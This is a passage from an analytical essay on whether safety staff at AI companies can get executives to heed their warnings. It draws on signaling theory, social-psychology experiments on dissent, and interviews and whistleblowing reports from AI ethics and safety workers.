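Experiments support the general idea but suggest that people hold back less than the theory predicts. In *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (Chung and Harbaugh, 2017), unbiased experts whom listeners might suspect of bias tended to recommend the opposite of what a biased expert would. The listeners didn't discount this advice enough.

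*Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) tested a situation closer to the worked example. The pool of advisers mixed well-meaning people with a computer that always recommended the most drastic action. Listeners were wary of that recommendation, so an adviser who thought it was right did best to suggest a milder step. In the first round, 21% of advisers toned down their advice this way, while 63% told the full truth. After 20 rounds of feedback, 45% toned it down. When Ballyk let advisers choose their advice specifically for a wary listener, 78% did. Many people apparently speak frankly because they haven't thought about how the listener will react, but safety staff who deal with the same executives for years have plenty of time to think about it.

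The loss of information can also be partial. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2024) compared what college students said about sensitive political topics in public and in private. Orlando's *Political opinions under pressure* reports that the public statements were 30 to 50% less informative, a serious loss but far smaller than in babbling, where statements convey no information.

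### How a loyalty signal can help

If suspicion is the problem, an adviser could try to remove it before she has anything to warn about. Telling the executive that she is no alarmist won't work, since an alarmist would say the same. A different signal might work, but *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains that a signal separates two kinds of people only if the kind the audience is looking for can send it more easily.

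In his example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the better workers half a unit of pay and the others a whole unit. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A better worker who studies keeps 1.25, which is more than the 1 they would get without studying. The others would keep only 0.5, so they don't study. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education teaches nobody anything.

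Spending a month fixing launch problems might work the same way for a safety lead. Spence counts psychic costs as well as money and time, and someone who thinks the company should never release anything would probably hate that month. Suppose all 700 honest advisers and 78 of the 300 alarmists do the work. The executive then starts out 90% confident that anyone who helped is honest, instead of 70%.

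When one of these advisers gives a warning, her standing afterwards is 82% rather than 54%, and the executive puts the chance of danger at 75% rather than 66%. She also has less reason to hide what she sees, because the next decision would now have to matter about 85 times as much as this one before she gained by misreporting. So commercial commitment can improve oversight both by making executives believe warnings more and by making honest advisers more willing to give them. Hollander's idiosyncrasy credit has a similar effect, but here the executive tolerates dissent because of what he has learned about the adviser, not as a reward.

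Honest people who refuse to signal make their own warnings less persuasive. If 100 of the 700 declined on principle, the executive would group them with 222 alarmists. A warning from that group would raise his belief in danger only from 50% to 56%.

### When the signal does harm

The example so far has no complacent advisers, who say "safe" regardless of the test results. They probably mind launch work the least, since they have no doubts to suppress and no testing they would rather do. Suppose the company fills a 40-person safety team with people who have signaled loyalty, and 20 are honest and 20 complacent. The honest advisers catch 80% of the dangers they review and the complacent ones catch none, so the team catches 40%.

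The executive may not notice that his team misses most of the dangers. The team rarely raises false alarms, and every warning comes from an honest adviser, so he can rely on each one as much as on any other honest warning. The credibility of the remaining warnings helps to hide this selection effect.

A signal also does harm if the adviser has to keep renewing it by staying quiet. An objection doesn't undo a month of launch work, but some executives may treat any objection as canceling the loyalty she showed before. Her standing would then fall 36 points, from 90% to the 54% of someone who never signaled. A colleague who never signaled loses only 16 points by warning, so the more trusted adviser has more reason to keep quiet.

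Even a well-designed signal takes time away from the job. Suppose launch work leaves the adviser less time for testing, and the accuracy of her readings falls from 80% to 70%. The executive still trusts her more, but after a warning he should now put the chance of danger at only 66%, the same as before she signaled. A "safe" report is also less reliable, because it leaves a 30% chance of danger instead of 20%. If he doesn't realize that her accuracy has fallen, he will be too confident in both her warnings and her "safe" reports.

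Companies can easily demand more of a signal than they need. In Spence's example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the workers perfectly. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 puts a heavier burden on the better workers, and employers learn nothing new. Spence also found stable situations in which everyone meets a requirement that conveys no information, because anyone who stopped would look bad. If every safety researcher is expected to pitch in before a launch, executives no longer learn much about a person who does, but the first person to stop would still look bad.

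### Pay that rewards agreement

Pay, like suspicion of bias, can distort advice. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to agree with their supervisor whenever their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgment of their work. This incentive comes from the company's reasonable wish to make people work hard.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who wants to know some number, which at an AI company might be the chance that a model could help an amateur build a weapon. An employee can work to estimate it, and the boss already has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can only judge the employee by how close the two estimates are. This rewards careful work, because a careful estimate is more likely to be close to the boss's, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

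Suppose an evaluator's tests point to a 10% risk, but she hears that her boss expects 2% and reports 4%. The boss takes the report as independent support for his view, although it partly reflects that view.

In Morris's model, the adviser hides warnings because the executive suspects her of raising false alarms. In Prendergast's, the employee hides warnings only from a boss who is relaxed about the risk, and exaggerates them to one who is worried. Neither the adviser nor the employee needs to feel any loyalty, although agreeing with the boss may look like loyalty, in a similar way to how optimism can help securities analysts' careers.

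Prendergast concluded that a company may do better to give up incentive pay so that its employees stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed, showing that a well-designed contract can get both hard work and truthful reports. Häfner and Taylor (2022), in *On young Turks and yes men*, found that paying an adviser to investigate a project gives her new reasons to misreport. She overstates her findings for expensive projects and understates them for cheap ones.

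Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to the original theory: a boss in this position should hide his opinion until the report is in, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions obvious. One suggested explanation is that these bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

Some people also gain by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue that an employee may defy an instruction in order to suggest that her own information is good. This motive seems quite plausible among AI researchers, many of whom admire independent thinking, and it would offset some of the pressure to agree.

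### Assumptions that fit AI companies badly

The adviser in Morris's model can't prove what she saw. If she could, her concern for her standing would make her tell the truth. Colleagues can check much of the evidence about AI models by rerunning tests and reading the logs, so Morris's model fits judgment calls better, such as whether a borderline result means that a capability has crossed OpenAI's High threshold. A company that wants honest warnings should therefore turn as many of those judgments as it can into repeatable tests.

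The executive also can't commit in advance to how he will respond. Morris notes that the executive would generally do so if he could, or would reward advisers for being right. Published thresholds partly commit him to a response in advance. Rewarding accuracy is harder, because even a launch that goes ahead may reveal little about whether an adviser was right. An AI model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster will usually not cause one, and the adviser who objected will look wrong.

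In the model, everyone knows which way a biased adviser leans. In an AI company, executives may suspect safety staff of too much caution, while a regulator or an independent director may notice their equity and suspect too little. The regulator or director would then be suspicious of a report of "safe", especially from an adviser who had just spent a month working enthusiastically on a launch. That work can raise her credibility with her boss and lower it with the people who oversee him. If a listener thinks both biases are equally likely, honest advisers can tell the truth in the version of the model with two messages. With more than two messages, Morris expects reports to cluster around the middle of the scale, so a report of "moderate" risk might conceal a lot of worry.

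Honest advisers in the model want exactly what the executive wants. Real ones may agree with him about the evidence but accept less risk than he does, perhaps because he worries more about a competitor. He could then fully believe a warning and launch anyway, and no loyalty signal would change his decision.

The worked example also oversimplifies alarmists by assuming they always warn. After a few launches, any executive would recognize them, and an adviser who had said "safe" even once would never be suspected again. Real suspicion is vaguer and harder to dispel. Morris found no general rule for how longer relationships change the result, but did show that an honest adviser can fail to tell the truth even when extremely patient.

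The model assumes even odds of danger to keep the arithmetic easy, but most launches are surely much safer. If only 5% were dangerous, honest advisers would warn less often, and alarmists would give a larger share of the warnings. A warning would cut the adviser's standing from 70% to 35%, compared with 54% at even odds. It would raise the executive's belief in danger from 5% to only 9%, compared with 17% if he were sure she was honest. If the possible disaster is bad enough, 9% is still ample reason to wait a month.

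## Experiments on who is listened to and who is penalized

Psychologists have set up small groups in which one member dissents on cue, to see whether the others follow the dissenter and what they think of that person afterwards. These psychologists disagree about whether conforming first helps the dissenter. Management researchers have asked bosses to rate employees who challenge existing practice, and have mostly found that bosses rate them lower.

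### Breaking the rules early or late

Hollander tested his theory of idiosyncrasy credit in *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960). His participants were male engineering students, who played a game in twelve groups of four. A fifth player in each group was a confederate, meaning that he secretly worked for Hollander. The game went like this:

1. The members agreed on rules for running the group, such as the order of speaking and whether the majority would decide.
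2. On each of 15 trials, every member recommended a row in a table of gains and losses, and the group chose one.
3. The experimenter announced a column, and the group won or lost the amount where the row and column crossed.
4. The confederate knew most of the answers in advance and was right on 11 of the 15 trials.
5. In most of the groups he also broke the agreed rules, by speaking out of turn or questioning majority rule. Depending on the group, he did so early, late or throughout.

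Hollander counted how often each group adopted the confederate's row. The groups followed the confederate more as the game went on, and he gained more influence if he had kept the rules in the earlier trials. Breaking them after a period of conformity did not obviously reduce his influence.

This fits the theory, but the game made it easy for the confederate to show his competence. Everyone saw after each trial whether he had been right, and his advice made the group money. A safety lead who asks for a delay costs the company money and may never get to show that she was right, so she would probably earn credit for competence much more slowly.

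Wahrman and Pugh got the opposite result with a modified version in *Competence and Conformity* (1972). The earlier their confederate broke the rules, the more influence he had, although the other players liked him less. Perhaps his rudeness drew attention to him just as he started to be right. For the safety lead, this would mean that she could get the extra month and still be passed over for promotion.

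In *Sex, Nonconformity and Influence* (1974), Wahrman and Pugh put a woman in the confederate's place among groups of men. Early rule-breaking lowered her influence, as Hollander would have predicted. Conforming first may matter most for people whose competence the group doubts from the start, which would reconcile the three experiments. That is only a guess, because the groups were few and the participants were students half a century ago. It is hard to find a replication of any of the three with a sample large enough by current standards.

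### Dissenting from the start

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought a minority could win people over by holding to its position, without conforming first. In 1969, Moscovici and two colleagues showed 36 blue slides to groups of four women and two confederates, and asked everyone to name the color aloud. When both confederates called every slide green, the women said "green" about 8% of the time. They did so only about 1% of the time when the confederates said "green" for 24 slides and "blue" for 12, and almost never without confederates.

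Moscovici's result seems to contradict Hirschman's view that predictable dissenters lose their power, but the women had no reason to suspect that the confederates wanted the slides to be green. Executives may well suspect that a safety lead wants a delay, and if they do, her consistency makes her look like one of the alarmists in Morris's model. The effect was also modest, at 8%, even though nobody had a motive to resist what the confederates said.

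Hollander and Moscovici's followers approached much the same question in different ways. In *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, Latane and Wolf (1981) complained that psychologists had split social influence into two subjects, one in which passive minorities yield to majorities and another in which active minorities sway silent majorities.

Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom compared the two strategies in *Social Influence by Group Members With Minority Opinions* (1982). In discussion groups of students, confederates either followed Hollander's strategy, going along with the majority on the early topics and dissenting later, or dissented throughout. Both strategies changed people's opinions. Hollander's did somewhat better overall because it worked better among men, while the two worked about equally well among women.

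A group's decision rule also affects how much influence a minority has. *Active Minorities and Social Influence*, a dissertation, reports that minorities had the most influence when the group had to be unanimous and the minority's position was close to the majority's. They had the least when their position was just as close but the group didn't need their agreement.

Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are closer to the second situation, since executives can decide without them. The result counts slightly against the small wins that Meyerson and Scully recommend, because a majority that can proceed anyway may ignore a modest request. But a small win often needs only one manager's consent and never comes to a vote.

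The same experiment found that men and women in the minority were equally influential, but group members of both sexes thought the women were less influential. A company that judges its safety staff by how influential they seem could therefore underrate the women.

### Who gets permission to dissent

Hollander's theory implies that people of high standing can get away with more, but researchers have found that some groups punish them more severely than ordinary members. In *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance*, Wahrman proposed a theory to explain both outcomes, in which the group's expectations of the person are central.

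Groups may also give permission to dissent to people who have not yet done anything to earn it. In the five main experiments in *Innovation Credit* (Abrams, Randsley de Moura and colleagues, 2008), participants read about members of a group, one of whom leaned toward a rival group's opinions. The researchers varied whether this dissenter was an ordinary member, a current leader, a former leader or someone about to become leader. Participants judged future leaders most favorably and gave them the most license to innovate, while current leaders got no such advantage.

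In a preliminary study, Abrams and colleagues asked 41 people whether new or former leaders should feel free to disagree with the group's past positions. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 6.05 for new leaders and 5.29 for former ones.

These participants had no history with the leaders they judged, so the experiments don't refute the idea that people build up credit over time. They do suggest that a newly appointed head of safety may have unusual freedom to object in the first few months. If so, using those months to prove commitment would waste some of that freedom. However, the participants were judging someone about to gain power over the group, whereas a head of safety gains little power over the chief executive.

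Status also matters when a junior person has to point out that a senior one is breaking the rules. In an experiment for Brody's 1975 dissertation, *The Relationship Among Status Characteristics, Performance Expectations, Procedural Expectations, and Violations of Procedural Expectations*, students played a word game against a confederate who broke the rules on seven trials. Half believed their opponent had higher status than they did, and half believed the reverse. After excluding ten people who did not meet the theory's conditions, Brody had 20 in each group. Those facing a higher-status opponent responded to the violations later and less often.

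They also liked the opponent less, so their silence did not mean approval. Brody connects such silence with earlier studies in which students asked a supposed counselor or psychiatrist yes-or-no questions, and the experimenters had fixed the answers in advance. Many students doubted their own understanding before they doubted the expert. An evaluator who sees an executive skip a safety step may likewise assume the executive has a good reason.

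### How managers rate people who challenge them

The evidence most directly about employees comes from Burris, whose *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) compared two kinds of voice. *Challenging voice* aims to change accepted policies or practices, and *supportive voice* aims to preserve or defend them. Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* describes the three studies:

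| Study | Participants | What happened to those who challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant survey | 281 store managers and their supervisors, in 281 restaurants | More often rated as poor performers |
| Role-play experiment | 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and professionals, acting as managers | Rated as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job; ideas less likely to win acceptance |
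| Team experiment | 51 teams of four undergraduates | Lower performance ratings, and less support for their ideas |

The restaurant survey covered real jobs and real ratings, but it can't establish what caused what. Employees with poor ratings may have more to complain about, or supervisors may hear a remark as a challenge because they already dislike the person who made it. The role-play experiment helps with this problem because participants had no history with the employee, who was fictional. They read material in which the employee was either challenging or supportive, then judged the employee's performance and loyalty, how threatened they felt, and whether they would adopt the idea.

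In the team experiment, the students ran an imaginary chain of small bookstores. They took the roles of chief of operations, retail manager, central warehouse manager and trucking operations manager, and had to decide how to supply a new music department. They had to deal with each other in person, though none of them depended on the leader for income.

Burris found that perceived loyalty and perceived threat both helped to explain the lower ratings. A manager may conclude that a challenger doesn't care about the organization, or may feel that the challenge endangers the manager's own position. A safety lead can reduce the impression of disloyalty by helping with launches, but that help protects her much less if the real problem is that her objection would embarrass her boss, as Jackall would expect.

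The penalty is partly reasonable. Existing practices often exist for good reasons, so a manager can sensibly demand more evidence for changing a policy than for keeping it. This could explain why managers adopt fewer challenging ideas, but it is a poor reason to think that the person who proposed the change is disloyal.

Safety advocates are often defending a policy the company already has, which Burris's definitions would class as supportive. Someone who insists that a model go through the tests in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is doing this, though an executive in a hurry may still feel challenged. An experiment could easily test whether the penalty shrinks when an employee presents the same objection as a defense of the company's published commitments.

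Most of what a safety advocate has to say is a warning, and warnings may be riskier than other ways of speaking up. MacMillan (2020) distinguishes *promotive voice*, which suggests improvements, from *prohibitive voice*, which draws attention to harm. Reviewing earlier research, MacMillan reports that employees regard prohibitive voice as especially risky. The review also reports that managers react defensively to challenges to the status quo and think worse of the employees who make them.

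Speaking up does not always end badly. *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, another study of managers' ratings and of dismissals, starts from conflicting earlier evidence on whether speaking up helps or hurts employees. Brykman and Raver offered one explanation for the conflict in *To Speak Up Effectively or Often?* (2021), where the quality of people's suggestions mattered more to their evaluations than how often they made them. This result favors a safety lead who raises one carefully tested objection over one who raises ten hunches.

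A leader's attitude to disagreement also makes a difference. *Contemporary Trends in the Analysis of Leadership Processes* (Hollander and Julian, 1968) describes an experiment by Maier and Hoffman with four-person role-playing groups. Groups whose discussion leader blamed conflict on "problem subordinates" reached distinctly worse decisions, while groups whose leader saw disagreement as a source of ideas came up with many more innovative solutions. Maier and Hoffman related the leaders' own perceptions to the results, so some of the leaders' irritation may have come from leading groups that were already arguing uselessly.

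Disagreement can also quiet people, even without a dismissal or bad review. Hollander and Julian describe an experiment in which Pepinsky and colleagues had groups either support or contradict a member. People who had rarely led became much more active when the others supported them, and people who had led a lot became less active when the others disagreed.

### Critics who seem to care

If managers penalize challengers partly for seeming disloyal, a challenger who is plainly loyal should fare better. The social psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues have tested something close to this by varying who makes the same criticism.

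In *"It's OK If We Say It, But You Can't"* (2002), Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson showed people criticisms of a group they belonged to and attributed them to an insider or an outsider. People took the criticism better from an insider. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor later found in *Shooting the Messenger* (2013) that outsiders gained little by making a stronger argument. If executives react the same way, they would take criticism less well from external assessors such as METR than from insiders, and stronger arguments would help little. However, unlike someone criticizing a nation's manners, assessors can show the company test results and invite it to repeat the tests.

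Insiders' criticism is better received when they seem to care about the group. Hornsey, Grice and colleagues reported in *Group-Directed Criticisms and Recommendations for Change* (2007) that newcomers met more resistance than established members who made the same criticisms, partly because people thought newcomers were less attached to the group. In *"You Can Criticize Because You Care"* (2004), Hornsey, Trembath and Gunthorpe varied the critic's attachment, and insiders who seemed not to care about the group lost much of their advantage over outsiders.

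These experiments are good evidence for the optimistic view of loyalty signals, because the researchers varied how loyal the critic seemed and kept the message the same. Reassuringly, the critic only has to seem to care about the group, which she could show in many ways besides promoting its products. But experiments usually convey the critic's loyalty in a line or two of text that participants have no reason to doubt. An executive who has heard many people profess their devotion to the mission may want proof that takes more sacrifice.

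An older field study by Nelson, as summarized by Hollander and Julian, points the same way. Among 72 men who had spent a year together in the Antarctic, those most liked as leaders had much the same characteristics as those most liked as followers. The main difference was that the popular leaders seemed more strongly motivated toward the group. Nelson did not assign motivation to anyone, so the men may have seen good motives in the leaders they already liked.

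Insiders do not always get better treatment. In an earlier experiment that Abrams and colleagues describe, some psychologists and some customs officers expressed identical opinions, halfway between the two groups' norms. Participants rated the deviant from their own group lower than the deviant from the other group. How an insider's dissent sounds seems to matter a lot. A safety lead who presents her objection as concern for the company may get the hearing that Hornsey's insiders got. If the same objection sounds like the company's outside critics, colleagues may judge her more harshly than they judge the critics.

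### Does loyalty make people speak?

Loyalty also affects whether people object in the first place, and committed members can be more outspoken. In *Avoiding Groupthink* (2009), the psychologist Dominic Packer reported that students who identified strongly with their university were willing to dissent about problems they thought harmed it, while those who identified weakly tended to keep quiet.

In *Loyal Deviance* (2010), Packer and Chasteen asked participants to think about how a group's norm might harm either the group as a whole or individual people. Thinking about harm to the group made strongly committed members more willing to challenge the norm, but it did not have this effect on weakly committed members, who had less reason to try to reform the group.

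Whether loyal employees at an AI company object to a danger might then depend largely on whether they see it as the company's problem. They might object readily to a launch that could ruin the company's reputation, but less readily to one that mainly endangered the public, unless they saw protecting the public as the company's purpose. Appeals to OpenAI's mission could therefore encourage dissent as well as loyalty to the company.

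*The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) found that people who valued fairness over loyalty said they would be more willing to blow the whistle, meaning to report someone's unethical behavior to a third party. To test whether those values were a cause, the researchers had participants endorse either fairness or loyalty before deciding whether to report. Those who had endorsed fairness were more willing. In a further experiment, the same difference appeared in what workers in an online marketplace actually did.

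When the researchers asked people to recall real decisions about whether to report wrongdoing, those who had reported it tended to cite fairness, and those who had not tended to cite loyalty. These recollections are weaker evidence, because loyalty is a more flattering reason for silence than fear is.

The two sets of findings are compatible because Packer asked about disagreeing with a group's norms, which a member can do within the group, while Waytz and colleagues asked about exposing a wrongdoer to someone else. Loyalty could easily make a safety researcher more willing to argue with executives and less willing to call a regulator. A company full of such people would have a lot of internal debate and few whistleblowers, which would be fine as long as the executives listened.

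### From a lower rating to a worse decision

Experimenters who assign dissent at random can show that it changes how people judge the dissenter. This penalty makes a company's risk decisions worse only if it also leads to self-censorship or a selection effect, and if the lost warnings were good enough to change a decision. None of the experiments on ratings or influence follows a group through all these steps.

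In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring problem with four candidates and divided the information so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong candidate at the start hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began with disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's initial choice was wrong.

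This makes it plausible that a safety team is worse off without its dissenters, even those who turn out to be mistaken. But the groups had a correct answer to find, and their members had no reason to fear one another. A launch review may have no clearly correct answer, and the most senior person there may have promised the product to customers.

Counting the warnings people give would not reveal how many they withhold. In a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021), Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan found that speaking up was more closely related to people's belief that they could make a difference, while holding back was more closely related to feeling unsafe. Some employees may therefore speak up often when they expect to make a difference, yet withhold the opinion they consider most dangerous to share.

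The biggest gap is that almost nobody in these experiments had an official duty to look for danger. Such a duty might protect a safety lead, because executives expect her to object and may not take it as disloyalty. It might also make her objections easier to ignore, as happened to George Ball. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving teams a launch decision with a hidden flaw that one member knows about, and naming a member as risk officer in half of the teams. In some teams, the leader would decide the bonus of the member who knew about the flaw. The researchers could compare how often each kind of team found the flaw and stopped the launch, and how the leader rated the person who raised it.

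## What AI ethics and safety staff say in interviews and surveys

Several research groups have interviewed people in technology companies who look for possible harm, either as their assigned job or on their own initiative. Most of these people worked on problems such as bias and privacy rather than catastrophic risk, and most of the interviews took place before 2025. They said they had a lot of responsibility but little authority, and had to persuade product teams because they couldn't give them orders.

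### Four studies from before 2025

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) describes "ethics owners", employees responsible for ethics across several parts of a company. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked people what helped and hindered their work on "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for efforts to make AI systems fair and accountable. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) calls similar staff "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to build support for their work one colleague at a time. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers software engineers more broadly, and few of its interviewees had worked for the largest technology companies.

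| Study | Period | Sample | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Published in 2019 | 17 interviews at companies with more than 1,000 employees, plus fieldwork | People with ethics in their formal role, or who had made it a personal mission |
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 interviews in 19 organizations | Contacts and referrals |
| Widder and colleagues | Survey from May to August 2022 | 115 survey responses and 21 follow-up interviews | Posts on social media and programming sites, and a developer meetup |
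| Ali and colleagues | Fieldwork in 2022, published in 2023 | 25 interviews, 4 of them with people outside ethics work | Direct messages to more than 150 people, and referrals |

### Launch dates, metrics and reorganizations

Product teams were mostly friendly to the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed, but the staff lacked the power to require changes and the money for better data and more testing. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

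Leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when a serious change would probably delay the launch. Staff who joined at the design stage had better experiences because the team could still change direction.

Companies judged product teams by numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and expected numbers from ethics staff too. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had to look for proof that his company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing its users down, but he never saw evidence that concrete. Rakova and colleagues found that 11 of their 26 interviewees did responsible-AI work as volunteers outside their official jobs. One interviewee reported that many volunteers struggled to fit this work into their performance reviews.

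Some of that unpaid work led to influence. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. This fits Hollander's idea that people contribute first and gain influence later, although these volunteers contributed by investigating risks rather than by helping with a launch.

Reorganizations could then undo the progress. James had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff lost relationships they had spent a long time building, and presumably any idiosyncrasy credit they had earned.

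The risk of speaking up fell on individuals. One woman told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on it". A man they call Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected that if something went wrong, he would have to blow the whistle without protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalized groups faced more of this pressure, partly because their experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up.

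These are the staff's own accounts, and the product teams had some reasonable complaints. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. Catastrophic-risk staff are better off here because they can point to thresholds like those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He argued that a small team could not audit every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had repeatedly criticized it in public for racial bias. The researchers also asked ten product managers at large technology companies about responsible-AI teams. Six replied, and only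 one had heard of such a team at their own company. Some ethics staff may therefore have been unknown to executives rather than distrusted, in which case signaling loyalty would not have helped them.

### Making the business case

Many of the interviewees got around their lack of authority by presenting ethical problems as business problems. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call Kate learned each company's jargon and very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics". She told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product", which in her experience everyone could support.

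Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed appealed to the company's reputation, asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a flaw before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. One ethics owner conceded to Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes money but said it "can save you a lot of money".

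These arguments sometimes worked. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues found an error in simulations of construction cranes, and the company investigated enthusiastically because several cranes had recently been in widely reported accidents. Another researcher worried that his project, which identified people from photographs of their faces, would enable surveillance. He told managers that the team was too small to build it and proposed software that would only check whether two photographs showed the same person, and they agreed.

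Business language is a weak signal of loyalty in Spence's sense, because anyone can easily use it. It probably works simply by showing managers what they stand to gain, so its use is not good evidence that executives demand loyalty. Metcalf and colleagues describe one ethics owner who was blunt in her judgments and spent a fair amount of her paid time criticizing the industry's failings. That would be hard to explain if every company required its staff to profess loyalty.

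### Concerns that don't survive translation

Widder and colleagues sorted engineers' concerns by how much of the business they called into question. The smallest were about bugs, followed by features someone had asked for, then whole products, and finally the company's purpose. The engineers found this last kind harder to resolve. An interviewee who worked for a payday lender thought the lending itself was wrong, but saw no point in raising it because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

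Even modest requests could fail. One engineer proposed that an app for tracking workers switch itself off when they left the work site. His manager shared his concern about privacy but refused because the change was too much work. Another engineer wanted to flag doubtful cases in software that might wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him.

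Business cases especially understate catastrophic risks, because the company would bear only a small part of the damage. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $50 million and would remove a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $100 billion. The delay prevents an expected loss to the company of only $10 million, so an honest business case would favor launching on time. But the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is about $1 billion, or 20 times the cost of the delay. The safety lead could exaggerate the risk to the company, but executives would then have reason to doubt her next business case. And since a company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, the gap between their losses and the total damage is widest for the worst disasters.

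Translating a concern into other terms can also hide it. The managers who dropped face identification had been told that the team was understaffed, so a larger team might restart the project without anyone remembering the worry about surveillance. This mild self-censorship leaves a misleading record even when the employee gets what he wanted.

Some questions never reach a manager. Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners often limited themselves to what they thought the market would allow. An executive told them that a company following rules its competitors ignored would be at a disadvantage. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) note that responsible-AI standards may seem to legitimize workers' concerns but can also limit which concerns count as legitimate. Such limits would narrow the staff's mandate without any formal reorganization.

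Several people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed described a problem best solved by not using AI at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to an AI product. At Rakova and colleagues' workshop, several groups wanted people and committees at many levels to be able to veto AI systems, with nobody able to override the veto for other reasons. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such veto.

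### Staff at frontier companies since 2025

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees who report problems, drew on interviews with current and former staff of frontier companies for its 2025 campaign *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. Many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

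That last remark is close to what Burris's experiments would predict, a loss of standing that doesn't show up in dismissal records. But AIWI was campaigning for better protection, and people who talk to such a group are probably unhappier than their colleagues. The Information reported that some companies were supportive of the campaign, while one, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

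A more systematic source is an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what stops people from speaking up and how companies evaluate their concerns. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. Respondents don't have to name their employer, which protects them but makes it harder to tell whether a problem affects one company or all six.

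AIWI has also reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22 of them. It drew on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. The six people who gave their names, some of whom worked at companies such as Tesla and Facebook, had all tried internal channels first. In all six cases the company changed something afterwards. AIWI chose from cases that had become public, so they are little evidence of how often talking privately to a manager is enough.

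Staff speaking anonymously to journalists made the other 16 cases public between March 2025 and February 2026. According to one account, OpenAI cut the time for safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had described similar pressure from launch dates, which in this case apparently affected tests for dangerous capabilities.

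Staff may also withhold information from outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that this is a particular risk if all employees benefit financially from launches or a higher company valuation. Employees may also fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests remedies including private interviews, a clear explanation of what staff may tell reviewers, and bonuses for compliance. The first two would suit the outside assessors OpenAI has let in. Bonuses are riskier because employees might earn them by reporting no violations.

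Many programmers feel uneasy about their work. *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (IT Brew, 2026) reports that more than half of the 421 developers in a 2024 survey used by Oslo researchers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. It adds that most would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. Anyone attributing silence among AI safety staff to the special pressures of a frontier company would therefore first need to compare it with silence among other engineers.

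### Earning influence from inside

Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, makes one of the better arguments for learning how to be useful inside a company. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of their interview, the main difficulty for Shah's team used to be working out the ideal approach. Now it is to "land the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation", so the team needs both researchers and people who can implement ideas. A good safety measure has no effect if the engineers who train the models don't adopt it.

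Being useful in this way doesn't require commercial commitment. An employee who persuades engineers to add a monitoring system learns how the company works, earns some trust and makes the product safer. The product is safer even if that trust never helps her win a later argument, but she wouldn't get that benefit from spending a month on a product feature in the hope of being heard next year.

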